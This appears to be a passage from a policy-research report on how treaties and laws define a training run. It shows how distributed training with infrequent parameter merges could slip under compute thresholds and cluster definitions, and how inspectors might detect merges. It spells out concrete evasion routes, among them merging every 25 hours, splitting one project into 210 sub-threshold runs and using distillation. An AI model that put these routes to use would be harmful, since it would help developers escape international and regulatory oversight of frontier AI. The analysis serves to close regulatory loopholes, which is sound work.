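A share of the run's total FLOP cannot be calculated until training ends. After 50 merges, a developer could declare the run finished and start another from the resulting parameters. Each stage would then have intervals of 2 per cent and escape the cutoff. Counting the earlier FLOP toward the new run's total would close this loophole, but replicas that were legally separate at the fiftieth merge would become a single run at the hundredth, after they had already done the computation. A share of the treaty's threshold would be known in advance, but it would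 again be an absolute number, with the same weakness for large runs.

Neither version measures how far the replicas have drifted. The same number of FLOP can come from many steps with small batches or a few steps with large ones, and fewer steps usually allow less drift. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates large batches much better than data-parallel training does, and that the best batch size grows with the number of replicas. A developer could therefore reach a FLOP cutoff partly by enlarging the batches, and lose less quality than the longer interval would suggest.

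## How do current laws and draft agreements define a training run?

None of the main laws and draft agreements that regulate training compute uses a synchronization interval to define a training run. Each has some other rule for which compute to add up, and these rules give different results for ten replicas that merge once a week. The European rules add up the replicas' compute however often they merge. The MIRI draft treaty probably treats them as one run, but a developer could use its wording to argue for ten runs, or even for 210. American laws add up successive stages of training and have no clear rule for parallel ones.

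### A run as any process that optimizes parameters

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradient-based or other learning methods. Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large-scale hyperparameter searches. This definition covers almost any kind of training, but it doesn't specify where one process ends and the next begins.

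The draft's definition is hard to apply to the developer with ten replicas of 2 × 10^23 FLOP each and a cap of 10^24. Training each replica is a process that optimizes parameters, and so is the whole project, which uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Because the draft prohibits any run above the cap, an inspector could argue that the project is illegal even if each replica's training is also a run. The developer could reply that the definition refers to "an AI", and that there are ten AIs until they merge. That reply is weak if the replicas are merged into one set of parameters every week. It is much stronger if they merge only once, at the end, particularly since plain averaging is not obviously a learning method.

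The mention of hyperparameter searches helps the inspector. In a search, a developer trains many copies of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate, and normally keeps the best. The copies never exchange parameters. If the whole search is one run, ten replicas that merge every week must surely be one as well. But the drafters may have meant only that each trial is a training run.

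### One project as 210 runs

The developer could also divide the project by time, and treat each stretch between merges as a run of its own. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s reach 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP in seven days, just below the level at which a run needs approval. Ten such sets would need about 21 weeks to reach 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the way of counting makes all the difference:

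| What counts as one run | Runs | FLOP in each | Under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One replica for one week | 210 | 9.6 × 10^21 | no approval needed |
| All replicas for one week | 21 | 9.6 × 10^22 | needs approval |
| One replica for the whole period | 10 | 2 × 10^23 | needs approval |
| All replicas for the whole period | 1 | 2 × 10^24 | prohibited |

The draft sets a cap ten times lower, 10^23 FLOP, for post-training, which it defines as a training run after a model's pre-training. If the first week is the pre-training, the other 20 weeks might count as post-training, because they start from parameters the developer has already trained. Most of the project would then fall under the lower cap. But each replica uses less than a tenth of that cap in a week, and all ten together stay just below it in any one week. An inspector would have to add up the weeks to find a violation.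 Over the 20 weeks, each replica uses about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice the cap.

The draft defines pre-training as the run that initially optimizes an AI's parameters, before any adaptation to a particular task or domain. This can naturally be read as a single run that lasts until the general training is finished, so the compute from all 21 weeks would be added together. On that reading, the 10^24 FLOP cap applies, and one replica's 2 × 10^23 FLOP is well below it. The draft has no similar wording for counting the replicas as one run.

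The draft agreement also has no rule for counting successive rounds of post-training as one run. Scher and colleagues explain that the 10^23 FLOP cap is meant for models older than the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had public weights. The drafters couldn't stop people from using these models, but wanted to prevent large modifications. Because the cap applies to each run separately, a developer could put an old model through ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, for a total of nine times the cap.

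Inspectors would at least see those ten runs. Above 10^22 FLOP, the developer has to hand over the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Code that loads averaged parameters from elsewhere would reveal a merge, and the inspectors could refuse. *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, a version of the treaty text published alongside a book that argues for a halt, has the same limits but a weaker check, because 30 days without an answer count as approval unless the authority extends the period. If the developer's count of 210 runs is correct, inspectors have nothing to review under either version.

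The treaty's technical body could propose a better definition, but the United States or China could veto it. In an emergency, the body's director can change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days without further approval, but cannot change the definition of a training run this way.

### Counting chips instead of computations

The draft's second line of defence doesn't depend on counting runs. A covered chip cluster, in the original wording, is a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Separate chips form one networked cluster if they meet any of these tests:

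- they are in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between the machines that hold them exceeds 25 gigabits per second;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

Covered clusters have to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. If the developer's ten sets of 16 H100s form one cluster, keeping them at undeclared sites is a violation, whatever the chips are computing.

Ten sets in ten cities don't meet the first test and can easily avoid meeting the second. An uncompressed copy of a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 288 gigabytes. If each site sent and received one copy a week, total traffic would average about 76 megabits per second, roughly a three-hundredth of the limit of 25 gigabits per second. Bandwidth usually means a connection's capacity rather than its actual traffic, but ten ordinary lines of 1 gigabit per second would still total only 10 gigabits per second.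 The drafters were thinking of training that needs faster links than weekly merging does, and they chose 25 because very few connections outside data centres are that fast.

The third test is whether the chips perform a workload together. Replicas that average their parameters over the internet every week do so in the ordinary sense of the words. If they merge only once, after five months, the developer can argue that each set of chips did its own work alone. The developer could even make that argument about weekly merges if couriers carried the parameters on hard drives, since the chips would not be networked at all. The frequency of synchronization therefore matters under the draft, because inspectors would have to decide how much contact makes separate chips work "together", and the draft gives no guidance on this.

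Read literally, the definition is also much too broad. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the size limit, which would include 17 H100s owned by 17 strangers. The drafters can't have intended this, because they allow small, separate stocks of chips to remain unmonitored, but the wording would be worth correcting.

Other clauses restrict evasion. Governments may not break up or reassign chips so that a covered cluster no longer counts as one. The owners of small sets may not network them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. The draft therefore restricts splitting up hardware, but it has no equivalent rule against splitting up a computation. A developer who bought ten small sets from the start has arguably not broken up anything. The ban on prohibited training doesn't resolve this either, because whether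 training is prohibited depends on what counts as one run.

### The memory limit

MIRI amended the cluster definition in April 2026. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the third test already banned distributed training but would be hard to enforce. An evader could hide thousands of chips at small sites, each below the limit. If inspectors found one site, the evader could deny that it was part of anything larger.

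The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have this amount. An inspector can apply the limit to a single site without proving that it is connected to another.

The change matters because older chips have more memory for each unit of speed. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, performs 312 trillion operations per second and has up to 80 gigabytes of memory. Under the original definition, an evader could put 50 A100s at one site, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory and slightly less computing capacity than 16 H100s. The new limit allows only 16 A100s, which have less than a third of the memory and computing capacity of 50. A site with less memory can't hold as large a model, so the evader may have to divide each replica of the model between several sites. MIRI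 estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

The amendment doesn't affect the developer with ten sets of 16 H100s, where each set has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The project's legal treatment still depends on whether the sets are working together.

### The European count

The EU's AI Act avoids much of this difficulty because its threshold applies to a model, not a run. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what a provider should include in that total. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively,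 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The rules for AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026).

As a general rule, the Commission expects providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the total includes the compute used to train those weights. Ten replicas trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. The total is the same whether the developer merges them at every step, every week or only once.

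The same rule covers existing weights that a developer starts from, so stopping a run and continuing it as a new job doesn't reset the count. The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. It chose this broad view because merging and similar techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

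If ten models were joined into one with specialised parts, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute used for the largest. They worried that adding up the compute for all ten would overstate the combined model's capabilities and discourage a useful technique. The Commission's guidelines are stricter, because their rule on combined weights has no exception for such models.

Adding up the parents' compute requires care when replicas merge repeatedly. Suppose ten replicas each use an amount of compute u between merges. The first merged model has a total of 10u. Each replica then starts from that model and uses another u, which brings its own total to 11u. If the developer simply added the ten totals at the second merge, the result would be 110u, although the replicas have used only 20u. At the third merge it would be 1,110u instead of 30u. Erben and colleagues avoid this by counting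 a shared base once and adding only the compute unique to each copy. The Commission doesn't spell this out but presumably intends the same method, since its total is meant to measure compute the developer actually used.

Providers have to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. A developer who plans to merge ten replicas must therefore add up their compute in advance, or give notice later if it only decides to merge them then.

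### Where the European count stops

The European total becomes less clear when a model passes from one company to another. The Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP.

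If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.15 × 10^25 is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the second company added only 28 per cent of the original compute, so by this criterion it is not a provider. The first company has to count later development only if it does the work itself or has someone do it on its behalf. It seems neither company would have to notify the Commission.

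Ten companies could each fine-tune the same public model with 30 per cent of its original compute, and none would become a provider, because each would fall below the one-third criterion. If someone then averaged the ten resulting models, the total compute behind the merged model would be four times the original, since the fine-tuning adds three times the compute of the base model. Under the rule on combined weights, the person who did the averaging should count all of it, despite having done almost no training. But the one-third criterion refers to compute used for "the modification", and it is unclear whether that includes training by other companies.

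For a joint project, the Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium. This approach would probably work for a run like INTELLECT-1, but it would be harder to apply to a project with no coordinator. The Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment.

Distillation is a larger gap, because the Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train the models that a new model learns from. A developer who averages ten replicas must count the compute of all ten, but one who trains an eleventh model on their outputs counts only the compute used to train the eleventh and to generate any training data that isn't public. Ten models that learn from each other's predictions during training, as in codistillation, would apparently count as ten separate models.

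Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company might try to avoid regulation by training a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP, keeping it off the European market, and selling a smaller student model that is nearly as capable. Harned also notes that this might not work, because the Act has other means of classifying a model as high-impact. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

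### American laws

California's SB 53 also applies its threshold of 10^26 operations to a model. The total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law doesn't define a training run and has no rule for merged models.

The number of merges could affect whether a model reaches California's threshold of 10^26 operations, although it doesn't matter in Europe. Suppose that a developer trains ten replicas with 2 × 10^25 operations each. If it merges them weekly, every replica starts from an existing model from the second week on, so its training is arguably a modification of that model, and the operations of all ten replicas count. Only the first week's operations are in doubt. If the developer merges the replicas just once, at the end, all the operations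 are in doubt. A regulator could treat all ten replicas as the original training run, which would put the model at twice the threshold. The developer could answer that the final model is a single replica, trained with a fifth of the threshold, and that averaging in the other nine was a modification that took almost no computation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but applied it only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, which would have closed part of the gap that the European guidelines leave. It had no rule for merged models. The governor signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

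An earlier federal rule shows how a definition based on the location of the chips can fail. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. According to Harned, a separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies applied the 10^26 threshold only to models trained in a single data centre with networking of 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Ten replicas in ten smaller data centres would not have met this test even if they had synchronized at every step, although everyone would call that a single run.

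SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same figures for clusters but didn't require all the machines to be in one data centre. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department also dropped that condition when it proposed a reporting rule under the executive order. Its draft covered machines connected "transitively", meaning directly or through other machines, by data-centre networking of more than 300 gigabits per second. Including indirect connections would suit replicas that exchange updates through an intermediary, but the speed requirement would have excluded almost any low-communication method. Companies would also have had to report each quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations. The draft defined a training run broadly, as a process in which a model learns from data, and like the MIRI draft it had no rule for deciding when several processes count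 as one. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department adopted a final rule.

### The definitions compared

The texts also differ in how they count operations. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Scher and colleagues use the plain total or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so training in 32-bit arithmetic would presumably count double under the treaty. But for the usual formats this changes the total by a factor of two at most, while whether ten replicas count as one run or ten can change it by a factor of ten.

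| Text | What it counts | Over what period | Are merged parents added? | Does it mention synchronization? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft, training run | FLOP per run: approval above 10^22, prohibition above 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | one run, with no rule for where it ends | no rule | no |
| MIRI draft, covered chip cluster | chips: more than 16 H100s' capacity or 1,280 gigabytes of memory | at any given time | not applicable | only indirectly, through chips that work "together" |
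| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | FLOP per model: presumption above 10^25 | from the start of pre-training through all later development by the same provider | yes | no |
| California's SB 53 | operations per model: above 10^26 | the original run and the developer's later modifications | no rule | no |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | operations per model: above 10^26, with a minimum cost | not specified | no rule | no |
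| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | operations per model: above 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | not specified | no rule | no |
| Commerce Department's draft rule of 2024 | operations per run: above 10^26 | one run, with no rule for where it ends | no rule | no |

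## What would each cutoff let an evader do?

Under any cutoff, developers could keep their replicas' compute totals separate by synchronizing slightly less often than the cutoff. With cutoffs of up to a day, an evader would probably lose only a small part of its compute this way. The loss becomes large if the rule allows only one merge, because copies that split early don't average well. If the rule covers even a single merge, evaders can use only methods that never combine parameters.

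The tests below assume a treaty that forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP and adds up the FLOP of replicas that synchronize at least as often as the cutoff. Training that took place before a developer copied a model counts towards every copy. Replicas that merge less often than the cutoff keep separate totals. (If every merge added up the FLOP of all the parents, there would be no need for a cutoff.)

### Every step

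If the law counted replicas as one run only when they synchronize at every step, it would cover ordinary data-parallel training and very little else. An evader could lawfully avoid the rule with the smallest possible change, synchronizing at every second step. The evader would lose 1.5 per cent of the compute, according to Rahman's formula for the loss from longer intervals with α = 0.05.

In practice, a developer would go further, because exchanging less often requires less bandwidth and is therefore cheaper. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed between data centres to keep the chips computing at least half the time. A model with 405 billion parameters needed 126.5 gigabits per second when synchronizing at every step, 19.3 when synchronizing every 10 steps, and 2.0 when synchronizing every 100 steps.

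Many developers would also cross this cutoff without trying to evade anything. The replicas in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, for example, don't all synchronize at every step, so a project with eight of them would count as eight runs.

### Every few hundred steps

A cutoff of 500 steps would cover all the large low-communication runs described so far, including INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. An evader could avoid it by merging every 501 steps, or every 1,000. In the first DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that perplexity was only 2.9 per cent higher when merging every 1,000 steps than when merging every 50.

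Better methods are also making long intervals cheaper. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, replaced DiLoCo's plain average with a technique from model merging. They break the averaged change to each weight matrix into separate directions, some much stronger than others, and give every direction the same strength. This stops a few strong directions from dominating the update. They call the resulting method IsoLoCo, and compared it with DiLoCo on a model of 178 million parameters with eight workers:

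| Steps between merges | Loss with DiLoCo | Loss with IsoLoCo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 60 | 2.957 | 2.907 |
| 120 | 2.976 | 2.944 |
| 240 | 3.008 | 2.991 |

IsoLoCo merging every 120 steps did slightly better than DiLoCo merging every 30, so the new method allowed merging a quarter as often without losing quality. Each improvement of this kind would make a cutoff fixed in steps easier to evade. However, IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo shrank at longer intervals, from 0.061 at 30 steps to 0.017 at 240.

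This cutoff would also divide ordinary projects arbitrarily. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small language model across research supercomputers. In one test, two groups of chips on the supercomputer LUMI trained together at synchronization intervals that varied 20-fold. Communication took between 90 and 99 seconds per synchronization at every interval, because it depends on the size of the model and not on how long the replicas have trained since the last one. Researchers who merge half as often therefore spend about half as much time on communication, which gives them the same reason as an evader to choose long intervals.

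Some projects would fall on both sides of the line because they synchronize less often as training goes on. *PowerScale* (2026) presents a method for saving energy when several data centres train one model. Its adaptive schedule synchronizes 2.43 times as often early in training as late, and used 60.7 per cent less energy than a fixed one. Such a run might synchronize every 300 steps at first and every 729 steps towards the end. In another schedule, described by He et al., the interval grows with the inverse square of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate quadruples the interval, for example from 200 steps to 800.

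A rule has to specify which of these intervals matters. If it used the longest, a developer could escape the rule by leaving one long gap between synchronizations. The shortest would be safer, because replicas that synchronized even once within the cutoff would count as one run from then on.

### A day: ten sites under a 10^24 limit

Suppose a developer has ten sites, each of which uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP over 100 days, and the treaty's cutoff is one day. Together the sites use 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit. If they merge their models every 25 hours, they count as ten runs, each at a fifth of the limit.

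At 30 seconds per step, 100 days is 288,000 steps and 25 hours is 3,000 steps, so the sites merge 96 times. Without a cutoff, the developer might have merged every 500 steps, as in the first DiLoCo experiments. The table compares the two intervals using η_H, the fraction of the compute that keeps its value at a given interval. The lower value of α, 0.05, is Rahman's estimate for a model with 250 billion parameters. The higher value is a more pessimistic assumption.

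| | H = 500 | H = 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time between merges | 4.2 hours | 25 hours |
| Merges in 100 days | 576 | 96 |
| η_H at α = 0.05 (extrapolated) | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| η_H at α = 0.10 (extrapolated) | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Remaining compute at α = 0.05 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Remaining compute at α = 0.10 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

On these figures, a developer that complies with the cutoff loses between 5 and 11 per cent of the compute's value. Training for another 5 days would make up the loss at α = 0.05, or another 12 days at α = 0.10.

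All four values of η_H are extrapolations. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have about 130 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, while Rahman fitted the formula to models with at most 16 billion. An interval of 3,000 steps also exceeds the 2,000-step maximum for fixed intervals in the language-model experiments.

The true loss could be larger. In Horoi and colleagues' sweep, DiLoCo's loss rose almost in proportion to the interval, by about 0.00028 for each extra step, whereas the formula assumes logarithmic growth. If that pattern continued, an interval of 3,000 steps would do far more damage than the table shows. But their training lasted only about 6,800 steps, so at H = 240 the workers merged 28 times. The ten sites would merge 96 times, which is closer to the 128 merges in DiLoCo's main experiment. It isn't known whether the number of steps between merges or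 the total number of merges matters more in a run this long.

The developer could also bring the interval back within the tested range by using larger batches, since Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works well with them. If each step processed four times as much data and took two minutes, 25 hours would contain only 750 steps.

η_H leaves out the loss from averaging ten replicas, which may be larger. A rough interpolation between Rahman's scenarios with seven and 34 replicas suggests a factor of about 0.6. At α = 0.05 the project would then be worth about 10^24 FLOP, no more than a single lawful run. If the loss were closer to the 6 per cent estimated earlier for four replicas of a 10-billion-parameter model, the project would be worth about 1.6 × 10^24. Horoi and colleagues' results favour the smaller loss. With eight workers, a 512-million-parameter model and H = 30, IsoLoCo reached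 a loss of 2.610, against 2.633 for data-parallel training. In any case, much of this loss comes from using ten sites at all, and the developer would suffer it at 500 steps too.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would know about all ten sites, because each site's training is large enough to need approval. The cutoff would determine only whether inspectors had grounds to object.

The same cutoff would affect some projects that aren't trying to evade it. *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (2026) proposes training wherever there is surplus renewable power. A coordinator sends the current model to every site with surplus power, the sites train until a timer runs out, and the coordinator averages their parameters, giving more weight to sites that processed more data. If no site has surplus power, training stops. Merges during one windy afternoon would fall within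 a one-day cutoff, but if two calm days followed, the next merge would fall outside it, even though no site had trained in between.

Scientists who share supercomputers have similar reasons to merge less often. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports on fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model for chemistry on four American machines (Aurora, Polaris, Frontier and Perlmutter). At large scale, synchronization waits were the main source of failures and wasted time, so the researchers want looser synchronization. If they merged daily, their work would count as one run, which seems right, and that run would probably be far too small for the treaty's limit to matter.

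### Developers who train in secret

The developer with ten sites merges every 25 hours so that it has a legal defence. A developer who trains in secret doesn't need one and can synchronize as often as the connections allow.

Rahman found that training across sites that are each below the MIRI draft's registration size could pass every compute threshold in existing laws and in the draft itself, but would cost more than using a single cluster. In one case, at 10^25 FLOP, it would cost about three times as much. These estimates assume that methods tested on much smaller models keep working at this scale.

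The replicas in Rahman's scenarios mostly synchronize every few steps or every few dozen steps, so any cutoff of several hundred steps or more would count them as one run. The project would already be illegal, but the authorities would still have to find it. *The Closing Window* similarly concludes that governments would need further monitoring or restrictions if developers could train dangerous models across individually permitted clusters.

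The extra compute needed to train across many sites may also fall. Horoi and colleagues tested up to 128 workers, many more than earlier studies. With 64 workers and a 512-million-parameter model, DiLoCo's loss was 8.7 per cent above that of data-parallel training, while IsoLoCo's was 3.2 per cent above. If the scaling law that Charles and colleagues measured applies here, DiLoCo wasted more than four fifths of its compute and IsoLoCo about half.

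### A month

A one-month cutoff would treat replicas as one run if they merged at least once a month. Over 100 days, the ten sites could merge three times, every 33 days, and still count as separate runs. Rahman's formula gives an η_H of 0.75 at α = 0.05 and 0.50 at α = 0.10 for this schedule, but there is little evidence for these figures because the interval between merges, 96,000 steps, is 48 times the longest one tested.

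An evader who trained for longer could merge more times. Rahman estimates that a developer might reasonably train for about two years under a treaty that slowed progress in hardware and algorithms. That would allow 23 merges at intervals of just over a month.

A medical project gives some evidence on how much a few merges can achieve. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, trained a model with 77 million parameters on intensive-care records from three American health systems. The records stayed in place, and a server merged the three copies of the model by averaging them. Every version went through the data once, but the number of merges varied. The researchers then tested how well simple classifiers could use the model's internal representations to predict 12 outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator,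 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 merge | 0.767 |
| 5 merges | 0.779 |
| 10 merges | 0.781 |
| 50 merges | 0.781 |
| All records in one place | 0.800 |

Five merges produced nearly all the gain that 50 did. If a large language model behaved the same way, waiting a month between merges would only slightly inconvenience an evader over a long run. But the tested model is tiny, and the test may miss some of the damage, because the classifiers can adapt to flaws that would ruin the model's own predictions.

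A large project would also have trouble with the first merge. Averaging copies that share only a random starting point usually produces a useless model if they have trained separately for a long time. The evader would have to train one model for some time before copying it to the ten sites, and this shared training would count towards every copy.

A one-month cutoff would cover most collaborations between institutions, including the hospitals if they merged monthly. This would rarely burden them. A model with 77 million parameters, for example, would have to process more than 20 trillion tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

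### Two or more merges

The next option ignores time and counts replicas as one run if they merge at least twice. To avoid being counted as one run, an evader could merge only once, at the end. This is the first cutoff that would seriously handicap an evader.

Suppose again that the project uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP and ten copies, with a fraction s of the total in a shared phase. No copy may exceed half of the total, so

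s + (1 − s)/10 ≤ 0.5

and s can be at most 0.44. In other words, the evader trains a common model with about 8.9 × 10^23 FLOP and gives each copy another 1.1 × 10^23.

The main Branch-Train-Merge experiment had almost the same proportions, and plain averaging wasted at least about half of its compute. At that rate, the evader's 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to at most about 10^24, which the treaty already allows. The experiment used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and gave each copy a different kind of text, so a large run on mixed data might do better.

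The evader would also lose time. If the ten sites trained the common model together, they would merge more than once and count as one run. One site working alone would need about 444 days for the shared phase, and the ten copies would then need another 56. The project would take 500 days instead of 100, unless the evader had a much larger cluster for the first phase.

A late merge is more useful when a single run has almost stopped improving. Huang and colleagues found that a single mid-training run improved at first, then levelled off and eventually got worse. When they instead trained separate branches of the same length from the same starting model and averaged them all once, the merged model kept improving as they added branches. An evader could therefore train one model close to the limit, then merge many short branches to get some benefit from compute above it. The evidence covers only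 this late stage and doesn't show that branches could replace most of pretraining.

Whether a project escapes the rule can depend on what counts as a merge. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, trained 16 copies of an image classifier on very different shares of the data. In each round, a copy had a 20 per cent chance of exchanging parameters with one other random copy. The individual copies performed poorly, hardly better than copies that never exchanged anything, but averaging all 16 produced a much better model. When the copies made no exchanges during training, their average had an accuracy close to zero. If the rule counted only merges of the whole group, this project would have one merge and escape. If it also counted exchanges between pairs, each copy would have about 60 merges over the 300 rounds,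 and the project would count as one run.

A line drawn at two merges would cover nearly all federated learning, however slowly it proceeds. Ten hospitals that averaged a model twice in five years would count as having done one run. The line could also link strangers who repeatedly merge one another's public models, and perhaps none of them would know the total.

### Any merge at all

The strictest cutoff counts computations as one run if anyone ever combines the resulting parameters. The European Commission's rule on combined weights works much the same way. An evader could avoid this cutoff only by never merging the models.

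Models trained separately can still work together. *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator made from several expert models. The developer sorts the training images into groups and trains one expert on each group, with no exchange of gradients or parameters. A small router network then learns to estimate which experts suit a given input. *Paris* (2025) describes an openly available generator of the same type. In its tests on smaller networks, using the two best experts at each generation step gave better results than a single model trained on all the images.

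With this approach, the developer has to store every expert after training, and using two at each step takes about twice the computation of using one. The results are for images, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* shows that developers can also combine the predictions of separately trained language models, and the Branch-Train-Merge experiments did this with 64 copies. A developer who wants a single model can distil the group into one, but this requires another training run.

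Developers of single large models would also fall under this line, because many average several saved versions, or checkpoints, from the same run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of a language model's pretraining, saved 25 steps apart. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the final base model was an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion of the run's 25 trillion tokens.

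This would do no harm if the rule counted shared training only once, as Erben and colleagues recommend, because the last checkpoint's total already includes the training that produced the earlier ones.

### The six cutoffs compared

| Cutoff | What counts as one run | Nearest lawful alternative | Cost to the evader | Innocent projects covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step | data-parallel training | synchronize every second step | about 1.5 per cent of compute, with savings on communication | none beyond ordinary training |
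| 500 steps | most DiLoCo runs | merge every 501 to 1,000 steps | slight loss of quality | training across supercomputers, energy-saving schedules |
| One day | replicas that merge at least daily | merge every 25 hours | 5 to 11 per cent of compute compared with H = 500 (extrapolated) | training on surplus renewable power, shared scientific models |
| One month | replicas that merge at least monthly | merge every 33 days from a common trained model | unknown, probably moderate in a long run | most collaborations between institutions |
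| Two or more merges | replicas that merge at least twice | one merge at the end | possibly all the benefit of exceeding the limit, and much more time | nearly all federated learning |
| Any merge | all computations whose parameters anyone combines | expert models with a router, or distillation | more storage and computation in use, or another training run | averaged checkpoints, souping, public model merging |

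### Can a line on a smooth curve be useful?

If quality falls smoothly as the interval grows, no cutoff marks a sharp change in danger. Ten sites that merge every 23 hours would produce almost the same model as ten that merge every 25, yet a one-day cutoff would make only the first project illegal. Developers near the limit would merge every 25 hours instead. The rule would also reward research into longer intervals, which people already pursue to save bandwidth and energy.

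Compute thresholds are open to the same objection, since nothing special happens to a model at 10^24 FLOP. But a developer who stays below a compute threshold gives up all the compute above it, while one who goes just beyond a one-day cutoff keeps the compute and loses a small part of its value. The smoothness of the curve is therefore not enough reason to reject a cutoff, which can still deter developers if they would lose a lot by evading it.

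The evidence doesn't support this defence for cutoffs measured in steps or hours. In the published experiments, synchronizing every few hundred steps instead of every step does little harm to training, and the harm shrinks as models grow and methods improve. The best available estimate for synchronizing once a day is modest harm that a few more days of training could repair. Nobody has tested synchronizing once a month.

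The defence is much stronger for the line between one merge and several, provided that the copies split well before the end of training. Branch-Train-Merge shows a large loss for language models in that case, and Zhu and colleagues show a complete failure for image classifiers that had no earlier contact. Burkhart and colleagues found a smaller loss, but their single-merge model still scored below 0.787, the average for the hospital systems' own models on their own patients. An evader limited to one merge might well do better to train one lawful model. But this deterrent comes from limiting the number of merges, and it would work equally well whether they were an hour or a year apart.

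## Could inspectors tell how often separate runs synchronize?

If a developer declares its training sites and opens them to inspectors, the inspectors could probably find out how often the replicas merge, because the code, logs and saved parameters would all show it. At undeclared sites, inspectors would have to rely mainly on chip records, network traffic and people, and only people would be likely to reveal the schedule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing power are what the developer claims and checking that nobody has undeclared uses, whether in known data centres, hidden ones or large scattered collections of chips.

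### What the records of a declared run would show

Inspectors would have the training code at the ten sites, which need approval under the MIRI draft. The code would show that the runs merge and how often, and the logs would show when each merge happened. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes inspectors also reviewing such code for new AI methods, so they would have a second reason to read it closely.

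Checkpoints provide separate evidence of synchronization. In the earlier example with two workers and H = 10, worker A starts each round at about 0.60, its own data pull it down to 0.21, and the merge returns it to 0.60. Another step on A's own data would have taken it to 0.19, so the jump must come from outside. Worker B's checkpoint from just before the merge is at 1.00, and averaging it with A's 0.21 gives about 0.60, which explains the jump.

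Real replicas would show the same pattern across billions of parameters. The distance between them grows while they train separately and falls to zero when they merge, or falls part of the way in methods that never make them identical. Inspectors would need checkpoints saved close to each merge. With one checkpoint a day, they might see that the replicas had drifted apart less than they would in a day of separate training, but they could hardly tell one merge from twenty. If the developer merges only once, after the last checkpoint, the checkpoints contain no trace of the merge.

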